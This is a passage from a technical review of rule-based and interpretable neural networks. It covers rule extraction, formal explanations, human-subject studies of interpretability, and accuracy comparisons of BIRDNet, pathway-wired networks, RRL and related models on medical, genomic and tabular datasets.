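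Kodavanti and colleagues tested the method on three medical datasets, with dense networks of 32 and 16 hidden units. They trained each network on patients whose measurements all lay in the middle of the range, and also tested it on patients with extreme values. The table gives averages over ten runs in which the middle range covered 80% of the data and the search favoured short rule sets.

| Dataset | Conditions in the rule set | Network, middle | Rules, middle | Network, extremes | Rules, extremes |
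|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.5 | 100% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 92.5% |
| Heart disease | 7.0 | 88.8% | 89.3% | 77.7% | 84.8% |
| Diabetes | 5.8 | 74.9% | 72.4% | 69.2% | 69.8% |

Without the preference for short rule sets, the averages were 39, 132 and 103 conditions, and the extra length did not clearly make the rules more accurate.

Kodavanti and colleagues report accuracy but not fidelity. The accuracies still limit how high fidelity can be, because the rules and the network disagree whenever the rules are right and the network is wrong. On breast cancer patients with extreme values, the rules were right 16.6 percentage points more often than the network, so their fidelity there was at most 83.4%. Kodavanti and colleagues present this as a strength, since the rules seem to capture principles that hold beyond the training range. It is a strength for predicting cancer, but a doctor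 who uses the rules to find out why the network fails on unusual patients would be reading a description of a different, more accurate model.

A comparison in the same paper supports Rudin. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rules directly from the patients' diagnoses, without a network. When both searches favoured short rule sets, the rules distilled from the network did better in 8 of 18 comparisons and the directly evolved rules in 10, so using the network did not clearly improve accuracy. It helped more often when the searches did not favour short rules, perhaps because the network smooths out errors in the diagnoses.

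Extracting rules from a trained network is more useful when the training data is unavailable, for instance because privacy restrictions prevent a hospital from sharing it. Kodavanti and colleagues simulated this by giving the network random inputs, drawn from each feature's range, and evolving rules from its answers. Accuracy dropped, in one breast cancer experiment from 89.9% to 82.4%. Many of the random inputs described patients who could not exist, and the rules had to imitate the network's arbitrary answers for them. Slack and colleagues exploited the same weakness in LIME.

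#### From a network to rules and back

Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic*, presented in 2026, fit a decision tree to a trained network, write each path through the tree as a rule, and compile the rules into a new network. Each of its layers stands for one rule, and fixed operations for AND and OR combine them. They tried this on breast cancer data from 569 patients and on a survey of diabetes risk, and then removed rules in three ways:

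- They deleted rules one, two or three at a time and measured the change in accuracy.
- They ranked rules by the importance of their features in the tree, and checked the selection by deleting rules.
- They applied the Shapley formula to rules instead of features, to find out how much each rule contributes to the output.

| Version | Breast cancer: rules | Accuracy | Diabetes: rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
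| Original network | none | 94% | none | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 14 | 89% | 31 | 72% |
| After deletion in groups | 11 | 92% | 28 | 73% |
| Chosen by feature importance | 5 | 90% | 11 | 66% |
| Chosen by Shapley value | 4 | 92% | 8 | 73% |

Most of the 14 extracted breast cancer rules had little individual effect on accuracy. Deleting any one of eight rules left accuracy practically unchanged, and deleting any one of three others raised it slightly. Deleting the most important rule cut it to 36%. Someone who read all 14 rules with equal care would have spent most of the time on rules that hardly affect the predictions.

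The published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 171 patients, so the gain from 89% to 92% is only about five more patients classified correctly. Alsowail and colleagues tried all 469 subsets of one, two or three of the 14 breast cancer rules. If they compared these subsets on the test patients, as their definition of accuracy suggests, part of the gain is probably luck.

Alsowail and colleagues do not report the tree's fidelity to the network. The original breast cancer network is 94% accurate and the full rule set is 89% accurate, so they must disagree on at least 5% of patients. As Alsowail and colleagues stress, the compiled network cannot make a prediction outside its rules. But a hospital that kept the original network for its higher accuracy and used the rules to explain it would be using them as an ordinary surrogate.

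### Conditions that make no difference

Even a rule with perfect fidelity can mislead by including conditions that the prediction doesn't need. Researchers studying *formal explanations* look for a minimal set of facts about a case that guarantees the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. Removing any fact from the set would break the guarantee.

A decision tree might first split patients by whether they are over 65. In both groups it then checks for fever, which always leads to referral to a doctor. If an older patient has no fever, the tree also checks for a cough. A 40-year-old with a fever follows the path "not over 65 AND fever". Since every patient with a fever is referred, "fever" is a complete explanation and the age condition is redundant, but someone reading the path could easily think the patient's age had played a part.

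*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) proves that a path in a decision tree can be arbitrarily longer than the smallest sufficient explanation. A rule in a DNF can also contain unnecessary conditions. Barbiero and colleagues give the example "(person AND nose) OR (NOT person AND nose)", which simplifies to "nose". Read separately, the two rules make it look as if being a person matters.

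Rule units therefore make this analysis easier but do not replace it. With true-or-false rules, a program can check whether any combination of the omitted features would change the prediction. The number of combinations doubles with each omitted feature, so large rule sets need specialised solvers. A network with continuous units and a dense head is much harder to check. Because a formal explanation's guarantee covers all combinations, including impossible ones such as a pregnant man, the explanation can include conditions that are redundant for every patient who could exist.

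### Do readers gain anything?

Kodavanti and colleagues count conditions to measure how hard a rule set is to understand. Barbiero and colleagues use a threshold of about nine terms, based on research on human memory. Neither group asked people to use the rules, so their figures measure length but not how well readers understand the rules.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) compared how well rules and feature weights help people predict a model's output. An anchor is a post-hoc rule for one prediction, such as "if fever and cough, then flu", which nearly always holds for similar cases whatever their other features. The participants were 26 students with some training in machine learning, who tried to predict the model's output on new cases. Their predictions were more precise and took less effort with anchors than with linear explanations, which list feature weights, or with no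 explanation. One likely reason is that a rule's conditions show where it applies, while a list of weights doesn't show how far from the original case it remains valid.

People who can predict a model do not necessarily make better decisions with it. In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa and colleagues gave 45 people a system that advised on insulin doses and explained its advice with rules, with examples, or not at all. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Neither kind of explanation improved their decisions, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

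*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) found a similar problem on a larger scale. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its output. Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Participants who could see the weights were also worse at noticing when the model made a serious mistake, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. The experiments tested weights, not rules, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason not to assume that seeing how a model works makes its errors easier to catch.

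The length and form of the rules also affect how well people can use them. In a 2011 study, Huysmans and colleagues asked 51 students to answer questions using decision tables, trees or lists of rules. The students did best with the tables, although all three can express the same logic, and they answered more slowly and less accurately when the models were larger. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage and colleagues varied the kind of complexity and found that new concepts defined in one place and used in another affected readers' performance more than repeated mentions of the same variable.

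That finding suggests that a flat list of short rules should be easier to use than a deep rule network, even if the list repeats the same genes many times, because every second-layer unit in the network is a new concept.

Dash reports no experiment that compares BIRDNet's rules with LIME or SHAP, and no experiment with readers. The nearest comparison is with logistic regression under a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. Dash leaves open whether that model's gene weights or BIRDNet's relations between pairs of genes are more useful for scientific analysis. Researchers could settle part of this question by giving cancer specialists either BIRDNet's top rules or an equally long list of weights, and asking them to predict the model's output for new tumours. Some of those tumours should be ones that the model gets badly wrong, because people in the apartment study overlooked mistakes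 when they could see how the model worked.

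## Measuring the accuracy paid and finding its cause

Whether rule units are worth using also depends on how much accuracy the network loses by using them. Finding the cause of a loss means separating the effects of sparse connections, binarisation and the choice of rules.

### What a fair comparison needs

The most direct comparison is with a dense network of the same width, trained in the same way, because any difference in score comes from the number or choice of connections. But a width copied from the rule network may make the dense network a poor model for the data.

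A fair test therefore also needs models that people would choose on their merits. One is sparse logistic regression, which uses an L1 penalty on the total size of the weights. This model is also readable, so a rule network that cannot beat its accuracy has to offer a better explanation. Ensembles of decision trees are usually harder to beat. A random forest trains many trees on random portions of the data and combines their votes. Programs such as XGBoost and LightGBM build boosted trees, adding them one at a time so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

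The features and rules must come only from the training part of each fold. Suppose somebody uses all 566 patients to pick the 2,000 of 54,675 gene measurements that best separate the classes, and only then sets some patients aside for testing. Even if every measurement were random noise, the chosen ones would separate the test patients to some extent, because those patients influenced the choice. Dash avoids this by repeating the F-test and the search for implications on the training part of each fold.

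A comparison should also report both AUROC and accuracy, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a network gives two sick patients disease probabilities of 0.48 and 0.45, and two healthy patients 0.30 and 0.20. Both sick patients rank above both healthy ones, so the AUROC is 1, the highest possible value. But if the network diagnoses the disease only above 0.5, it classifies all four patients as healthy, and its accuracy is 50%.

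### BIRDNet on six datasets

Dash's comparison meets these requirements, except that it includes no boosted trees. The table gives averages over five folds. For datasets with more than two classes, AUROC is the average of one score per class, each comparing that class with all the others.

| Dataset | Samples | Classes | AUROC: BIRDNet | Dense twin | L1 logistic | Random forest | Accuracy: BIRDNet | Dense twin | L1 logistic | Random forest |
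|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse proteins | 1,080 | 8 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| TCGA RPPA (tumour proteins) | 7,500 | 27 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.956 |
| GSE39582 (colon cancer) | 566 | 6 | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.972 | 0.756 | 0.822 | 0.806 | 0.811 |
| UCI gene expression | 801 | 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
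| METABRIC (breast cancer) | 1,974 | 6 | 0.947 | 0.960 | 0.964 | 0.966 | 0.753 | 0.770 | 0.792 | 0.798 |
| TCGA RNA-seq (26 cancers) | 10,051 | 26 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.915 | 0.959 | 0.970 | 0.944 |

BIRDNet's AUROC is within 0.02 of the best baseline's on every dataset. On four of the six datasets, every model scores at least 0.996, so AUROC barely distinguishes them. On the other two, the colon and breast cancer datasets, BIRDNet has the lowest AUROC of the four models.

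The differences in accuracy are larger. BIRDNet is about 6.5 points below the best baseline on colon cancer, 5.5 on TCGA RNA-seq and 4.5 on METABRIC. On colon cancer, it misclassifies about 138 of the 566 patients, while its dense twin misclassifies about 101. On TCGA RNA-seq, it makes about 850 errors, nearly three times as many as logistic regression, even though its AUROC of 0.996 is close to 1.000.

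The mask causes only part of the gap on some datasets. On METABRIC, BIRDNet is 1.7 points less accurate than its dense twin, and the twin is 2.8 points less accurate than the random forest. An ordinary network of the same shape therefore has most of BIRDNet's 4.5-point shortfall. On colon cancer, the twin is the most accurate of the four models, so the whole gap comes from the mask.

Dash reports that L1 logistic regression matches or exceeds BIRDNet's AUROC on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, TCGA RPPA, the two scores are identical to three decimal places. Logistic regression is also more accurate on all six, though by only 0.1 points on TCGA RPPA. Dash therefore claims no predictive advantage for BIRDNet over logistic regression.

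All these scores come from one random seed. On colon cancer, BIRDNet's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.7 points across folds, compared with 1.7 for the twin. The 6.6-point difference between their averages is probably real, but the 1.7-point difference on METABRIC is no larger than the usual variation across folds and could be due to chance.

Some of the lost accuracy may also be recoverable. If BIRDNet ranks patients well within each class but scores some classes too high or too low, rescaling the scores after training could correct some predictions without changing any rule. The gain in accuracy would show how much of the loss comes from the scores' scale.

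### Splitting the loss

To find out what the mined implications contribute, Dash trained two matched controls. In both, every rule unit has two inputs, as in BIRDNet, and the training is the same.

*BIRDNet-Shuffle* keeps the pattern of connections but swaps the features around within it. If STARD3 originally fed 40 units, another gene now feeds those 40. The network still uses a few features heavily and others rarely, but the features that share a unit no longer form a mined implication. *BIRDNet-Random* draws the feature pairs at random, which also evens out how often each feature appears.

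Comparing the four networks in order splits the change in AUROC into three parts.

| | Colon cancer | METABRIC | TCGA RNA-seq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense twin | 0.976 | 0.960 | 0.999 |
| Random pairs | 0.982 | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| Shuffled pairs | 0.978 | 0.962 | 0.998 |
| Mined pairs (BIRDNet) | 0.958 | 0.947 | 0.996 |
| Effect of allowing only two inputs per unit | +0.006 | +0.010 | 0.000 |
| Effect of using features unevenly | −0.004 | −0.008 | −0.001 |
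| Effect of the mined pairing | −0.020 | −0.015 | −0.002 |
| Total | −0.018 | −0.013 | −0.003 |

On these datasets, a sparse network with two inputs per unit does at least as well as one in which every unit receives all 2,000 genes, perhaps because the restriction keeps it from learning accidental details of a few hundred or a few thousand samples. The loss in accuracy comes from the choice of connections. Replacing random pairs of inputs with mined ones lowers AUROC by 0.024 on colon cancer and 0.023 on METABRIC.

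On both datasets, the network with random pairs has a higher AUROC than all the baselines, including the random forest. Someone who wanted only a sparse and accurate network would have no reason to mine implications first.

The differences on individual datasets also favour shuffled pairs. Dash applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the larger ones favour one side, and got a p-value of 0.031 for shuffled pairs being better than mined ones. With six datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/64, or about 0.016. A value of 0.031, the next smallest, means that the shuffled network did better on five datasets and BIRDNet did better on one, by the smallest margin of the six.

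The smaller effects in the table are less certain. Dash published only average scores for the controls, and the gain of 0.006 from sparsity on colon cancer is about half the variation in BIRDNet's score between folds. Different random pairs might also give slightly different scores. Dash published no accuracy figures for the controls, so the 6.5-point loss in accuracy on colon cancer cannot be divided in this way. It may have the same cause as the loss in AUROC, but badly scaled class scores would lower accuracy without changing AUROC.

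Dash concludes that the mined graph contributes meaning rather than predictive power, since a random pair of genes does not correspond to an implication. This is true of the pair, but the truth-table comparison showed that BIRDNet's units do not compute their implications. A unit that receives two random genes with positive weights also responds most strongly when both are high, and a reader can describe it in the same words as a unit with a mined pair. The mined pair adds a known relation between the two genes in the data, which may help a biologist understand why they matter together.

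### Are the mined pairs redundant?

The loss may occur because the mined pairs are redundant, since BIRDNet's ranking by p-value favours nearly interchangeable features. A group of 100 genes that rise and fall together contains 4,950 pairs, almost enough to fill a layer of 5,000 units, and that layer would measure little besides the group's activity. By contrast, 5,000 random pairs drawn from 2,000 genes would be expected to include all but about 13 of the genes.

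The arithmetic of a single unit shows the same problem. If two standardised features have correlation r, their sum has variance 2 + 2r and their difference has variance 2 − 2r. For two genes with a correlation of 0.9, the sum accounts for 95% of the combined variance of the sum and difference, so a unit that adds the genes carries little more information than either gene alone. For two uncorrelated genes, the sum accounts for only half, and the unit mixes two separate pieces of information. Later layers can separate them by comparing several units that share a gene.

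Redundancy also helps, because adding two measurements of the same thing averages out some of their noise. The conjecture therefore holds only if losing variety hurts accuracy more than reducing noise helps it.

A further experiment on METABRIC fits this explanation. Dash selected the 2,000 genes by how much they varied, ignoring class labels, instead of by the F-test. BIRDNet's AUROC rose from 0.947 to 0.959, and the gap between it and the shuffled network shrank from 0.015 to 0.002. The shuffled network must therefore have scored about 0.961, almost the same as before, so the change noticeably helped only the mined pairs.

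Many of the genes the F-test selects may follow the same process, such as cell division, and would then produce a large group of interchangeable pairs. Genes selected for their variance may be more diverse. This would explain why the selection method mattered for mined pairs but not for shuffled ones, which break up such groups. But the experiment covers only one dataset, and the improvement of 0.012 is not much larger than the variation between folds.

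Other explanations are possible. If the mined implications leave some genes unconnected, shuffling also changes which genes the network can use, and the newly connected genes may be more informative. The weights' starting signs may also matter, because a unit that starts by adding the values of two similar genes doesn't at first capture the difference between them.

One could test whether redundancy causes the loss by limiting how many units each gene may feed, or by skipping an implication if the layer already contains a similar one. If it does, such a network should be nearly as accurate as the random one while every unit still corresponds to a mined implication. That would remove most of the apparent conflict between meaning and accuracy.

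### Random wiring in pathway networks

Networks wired from biological databases raise the same question, and *Sparsity is All You Need* examines it on a larger scale. The researchers listed 20 models that use pathway databases and ran 15 of them, leaving out those with missing code or data. For each model, they built a second version in which each pathway had the same number of genes, but chosen at random. They trained both versions on 20 different splits of the data into training and test sets. The settings came from the original models or from tuning the pathway version, so any advantage from tuning should have favoured the real pathways.

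No pathway model was significantly better than its randomised version, and three were significantly worse. The table shows those three, along with P-NET, whose importance scores depend partly on its wiring, as shown earlier, and PINNet, a model for Alzheimer's disease. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients whose order of survival the model predicts correctly; random guessing gives 0.5. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains.

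| Model | Prediction | Measure | Real pathways | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPVNN | cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| DeepKEGG | cancer recurrence | AUROC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathDNN | response to drugs | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| P-NET | metastasis | AUROC | 0.899 | 0.892 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUROC | 0.974 | 0.974 |

The three significant differences are small, and the average for MPVNN combines large differences in opposite directions. For colorectal cancer, its C-index was 0.651 with real pathways and 0.746 with random ones, but for liver cancer it was 0.710 with real pathways and 0.598 with random ones. With so many models and tests, a few significant results could also arise by chance. It is therefore safer to conclude that the pathways gave no general advantage than to conclude that random wiring is better.

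Some of the comparisons could not have detected a modest benefit. PathGNN used data from only 269 patients, and its AUROC varied by about 0.06 between runs, ten times the difference between its two versions. Still, if curated pathways were as useful for prediction as their developers hoped, a clear advantage should have appeared in at least one of 15 models.

The researchers also checked whether the random networks they had first compared with the pathways were unusually good. They generated 30 randomised versions of each of five models and trained each version 20 times. The average scores agreed with those of the first randomised versions. This check would be a useful addition to Dash's controls.

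In another experiment, the researchers removed the most predictive features step by step, in case these had hidden the pathways' contribution. The two versions still performed about equally well. The researchers suggest that pathway databases leave out important genes and don't capture how pathways vary between cells and change during disease.

Despite its title, the study gives better evidence against the pathways than for sparsity. Its main comparison keeps the number of connections constant, so it cannot show that sparsity helps. A separate experiment with five of the models removed between 60% and 99% of the connections at random. The databases' level of sparsity was never better than the best level in this range, and for two models it was significantly worse. But the researchers acknowledge that they identified the best level on the test data, which makes it look better than it would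 on new patients. BIRDNet's dense twin gives more direct evidence that sparsity does no harm, though only for six datasets and one design.

#### Known disease genes in both versions

Like the shuffled T-cell networks, the randomised models in *Sparsity is All You Need* still picked out known disease genes. Of DeepKEGG's 100 most important features, 21 were known to be tumour-related in the version with real pathways and 20 in the randomised version. In PINNet, genes already associated with Alzheimer's disease were significantly more important than others in both versions.

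This is unsurprising, because both versions receive the same named genes, and a gene that predicts the disease can stand out however the network groups it. The figures of 21 and 20 are not enough to establish whether either version did better than chance, since that depends on how many of DeepKEGG's few thousand features are on the list of tumour-related features.

For two other models, the researchers compared the whole ranking of features between the versions and found correlations of 0.40 and 0.56, which they consider fairly high. Interpreting these values would require knowing the correlation between two training runs of the same version, which earlier retraining experiments suggest can be well below 1.

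These tests concern the importance of input genes. The hidden units of a randomised network do not correspond to pathways, so the results neither support nor refute explanations such as "this pathway matters for metastasis". But someone who needs only a list of genes could get a similar one from a random network.

#### When supplied rules do help

KBANN's success with an expert's promoter rules is consistent with these findings, because those rules contain more information than a pathway database does. They specify what to look for at each position and how to combine the results, so the network can start with weights that express them. A pathway database only lists which genes belong together, and the network has to learn the weights in training.

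### Networks that learn their rules

When a network learns its rules, training selects the connections for their effect on the prediction, so the problem with BIRDNet's pairs should not arise. The remaining loss of accuracy comes from true-or-false conditions, the form of the rules, and limits on the number of rules.

#### RRL and boosted trees

Wang and colleagues compared the 2023 version of RRL with 14 other models on 14 datasets, using the F1 score averaged over the classes. RRL had the best average rank at 2.50, followed by XGBoost at 3.50 and LightGBM at 3.86. A dense ReLU network had an average rank of 6.79. The table shows half of the datasets.

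| Dataset | Features | RRL | XGBoost | Dense network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 14 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 77.2 | 74.7 | 72.4 | 69.8 |
| Chess endgames (18 classes) | 6 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 77.9 | 33.1 |
| Connect-4 | 42 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 49.9 |
| Smartphone sensors | 561 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Facebook pages | 4,714 | 90.1 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
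| Fashion | 784 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 84.5 |

RRL scored higher than XGBoost on eight of the 14 datasets and lower on six, mostly by small margins. An average rank counts a win by 0.03 points the same as a win by several points, so these results suggest that RRL is about as accurate as boosted trees, rather than clearly better.

RRL also did at least as well as the dense network on every dataset, but partly because the dense network was a weak baseline. On a dataset of 178 wines, the dense network scored 76.1, while logistic regression scored 95.2 and RRL 98.4. The dense network was probably not trained well, since it did so much worse than a simple linear model.

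These scores also suggest that a model loses little accuracy by using true-or-false conditions if it can choose from enough thresholds. RRL turns every numerical feature into such conditions, and boosted trees also only compare features with thresholds. Yet both outperform the dense network, which receives the original numbers, on most of the datasets.

#### The cost of a short list of rules

RRL achieves its accuracy with long lists of rules. Perreault and colleagues compared their Neural Logic Network with RRL, XGBoost and a decision diagram, which is a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. The rule counts are averages over five folds.

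| Dataset | Neural Logic Network: F1 | Rules | RRL: F1 | Rules | Decision diagram: F1 | Rules | XGBoost: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (two classes) | 99.3 | 9 | 99.5 | 462 | 97.9 | 19 | 99.3 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 | 7 | 98.9 | 35 | 97.7 | 3 | 99.0 |
| Wine | 94.4 | 29 | 95.6 | 39 | 95.9 | 4 | 98.2 |
| MONK-2 | 79.2 | 19 | 95.3 | 101 | 66.7 | 17 | 87.9 |
| Balance scale (values as categories) | 53.8 | 72 | 78.8 | 169 | 53.3 | 23 | 66.9 |
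| Census | 65.4 | 69 | 80.3 | 2,855 | 60.5 | 6 | 70.5 |

On the chess data, the Neural Logic Network's nine rules do practically as well as 462 rules or an ensemble of trees. The network also loses little on kidney disease. On the balance scale data, it falls 25 points behind RRL because a DNF has to list combinations of weight and distance one by one. RRL's final weighted sum can add up the evidence from each side, so it approximates the comparison between them better. Using a DNF therefore lowers accuracy only slightly when a short one describes the classes well, but lowers it a lot when the classes depend on comparing quantities.

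The two designs differ in more than their output layer, so a closer test would train RRL's logical layers once with a weighted sum as the output and once with an OR. The Neural Logic Network's DNF could represent all of MONK-2's rules, so its failure to learn them all was a failure of training.

The census scores need special caution. RRL has almost the same F1 score here as in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but XGBoost has 70.5 instead of 80.6, possibly because the two XGBoost figures use different definitions of F1. If XGBoost scored 70.5 on one class and about 91 on the other, its average over both would be about 81, close to Wang and colleagues' figure. RRL's score may then be such an average, while the other models' scores cover only one class. In that case, the apparent 15-point gap between RRL and the Neural Logic Network would greatly overstate the difference between them.

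Qiao and colleagues' 2021 experiments with DR-Net show how much accuracy remains when the list of rules is very short. They measured a rule set's complexity as its number of rules plus its number of conditions, so one can estimate the number of rules from the complexity.

| Dataset | DR-Net: accuracy | Rules (approximate) | Random forest | Dense network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-ray telescope | 84.4% | 18 | 86.5% | 87.1% |
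| Census | 83.0% | 6 | 82.6% | 84.3% |
| Home-equity loans | 69.7% | 2 | 70.3% | 70.6% |

Two rules for the loan data come within a percentage point of the accuracy of a six-layer dense network. The largest loss in the table is 2.7 points, on the telescope data, whose features are all numerical. On house prices, the fourth dataset, DR-Net was also within 3 points of both models. Qiao and colleagues converted all features to true-or-false conditions before training any of the models, so these differences don't include any accuracy lost in the conversion.

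A dense network's 1.3-point advantage on the census data may matter to a bank with millions of customers, but a doctor or loan officer who has to justify each decision may be better off with six rules. These scores and BIRDNet's come from different datasets and measures, so we cannot tell from them which kind of rule network is more accurate.

#### Neural Reasoning Networks

*Neural Reasoning Networks* (Carrow, Erwin and colleagues, 2025) describes a design between the fixed formulas of Logical Neural Networks and the freely learned rules of RRL. Its units use the weighted AND and OR of Logical Neural Networks, but the network learns which conditions to connect. A negative weight negates an input, as in Neural Logic Networks.

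Gradient descent adjusts the weights, while a multi-armed bandit proposes connections. A bandit repeatedly chooses among options and gradually favours those that have worked well. This one starts with a statistical score of how closely each feature is related to the class. When a proposed network reduces the error, the bandit can reward that network's features according to the weights they received, which makes them more likely to appear in later proposals.

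To explain a prediction for one case, the method drops every OR branch that is false for that case and merges overlapping conditions, so "x is above 3 AND x is above 5" becomes "x is above 5". The result is a single AND of conditions that the case satisfies. This explanation is easy to read but does not always describe how the unit behaves. For example, with the bias at its usual value of 1 and weights of 0.3 on two conditions, the AND formula still gives 0.4 when both are false.

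Carrow and colleagues tested the design on 22 datasets. They report a higher AUROC than a dense network's and no statistically significant difference from random forests, XGBoost or another form of boosted trees. The network needed about 1,000 parameters, less than a hundredth of the average for the models they compared it with. A test on 22 datasets can miss a small difference, so the result does not prove that the models are equally accurate. Several other neural networks also matched the tree ensembles, which Carrow and colleagues note contradicts earlier findings. The results of such comparisons evidently depend on which datasets researchers choose and how carefully they tune each model.

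In 2024, Yue and Jha similarly reported that their logic gate networks had accuracy comparable to or better than that of ordinary neural networks on 20 classification tasks.

### How far the results carry

Most of the scores for networks that learn their rules date from 2021 to 2024, and even the more recent comparisons use older models. Dash's 2026 paper uses logistic regression, a random forest and a dense twin, Perreault and colleagues use XGBoost as their unrestricted baseline, and the other neural networks that Carrow and colleagues tested date from 2022 or earlier. A rule network that matches XGBoost may still be less accurate than the strongest tabular models of 2025 and 2026. For anyone choosing a model now, a fair comparison would include one of those, tuned as carefully as the rule network.

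The results carry over to images only in a limited way. The "fashion" dataset in Wang and colleagues' table appears to consist of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, with the brightness of each pixel as one of 784 features. RRL came within half a point of the best model on it. But the comparison included no network designed for images, and these pictures are much simpler than photographs.

Good accuracy on pixels would not make the rules readable either. A condition such as "pixel 312 is brighter than 0.4" is exact but doesn't describe anything a person would name. If the object moves a few pixels to the left, the same condition tests a different part of it. In gene data, by contrast, each column holds the same gene for every patient.

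Text poses a similar problem, because a word's meaning depends on its context and its position varies from one sentence to the next. A rule network could use conditions such as "the document contains the word 'refund'", but these ignore word order. For text or photographs, another network would first have to detect named concepts for the rules to use. The accuracy and the meaning of the rules would then depend on that detector, which tests on tables of measurements do not evaluate.
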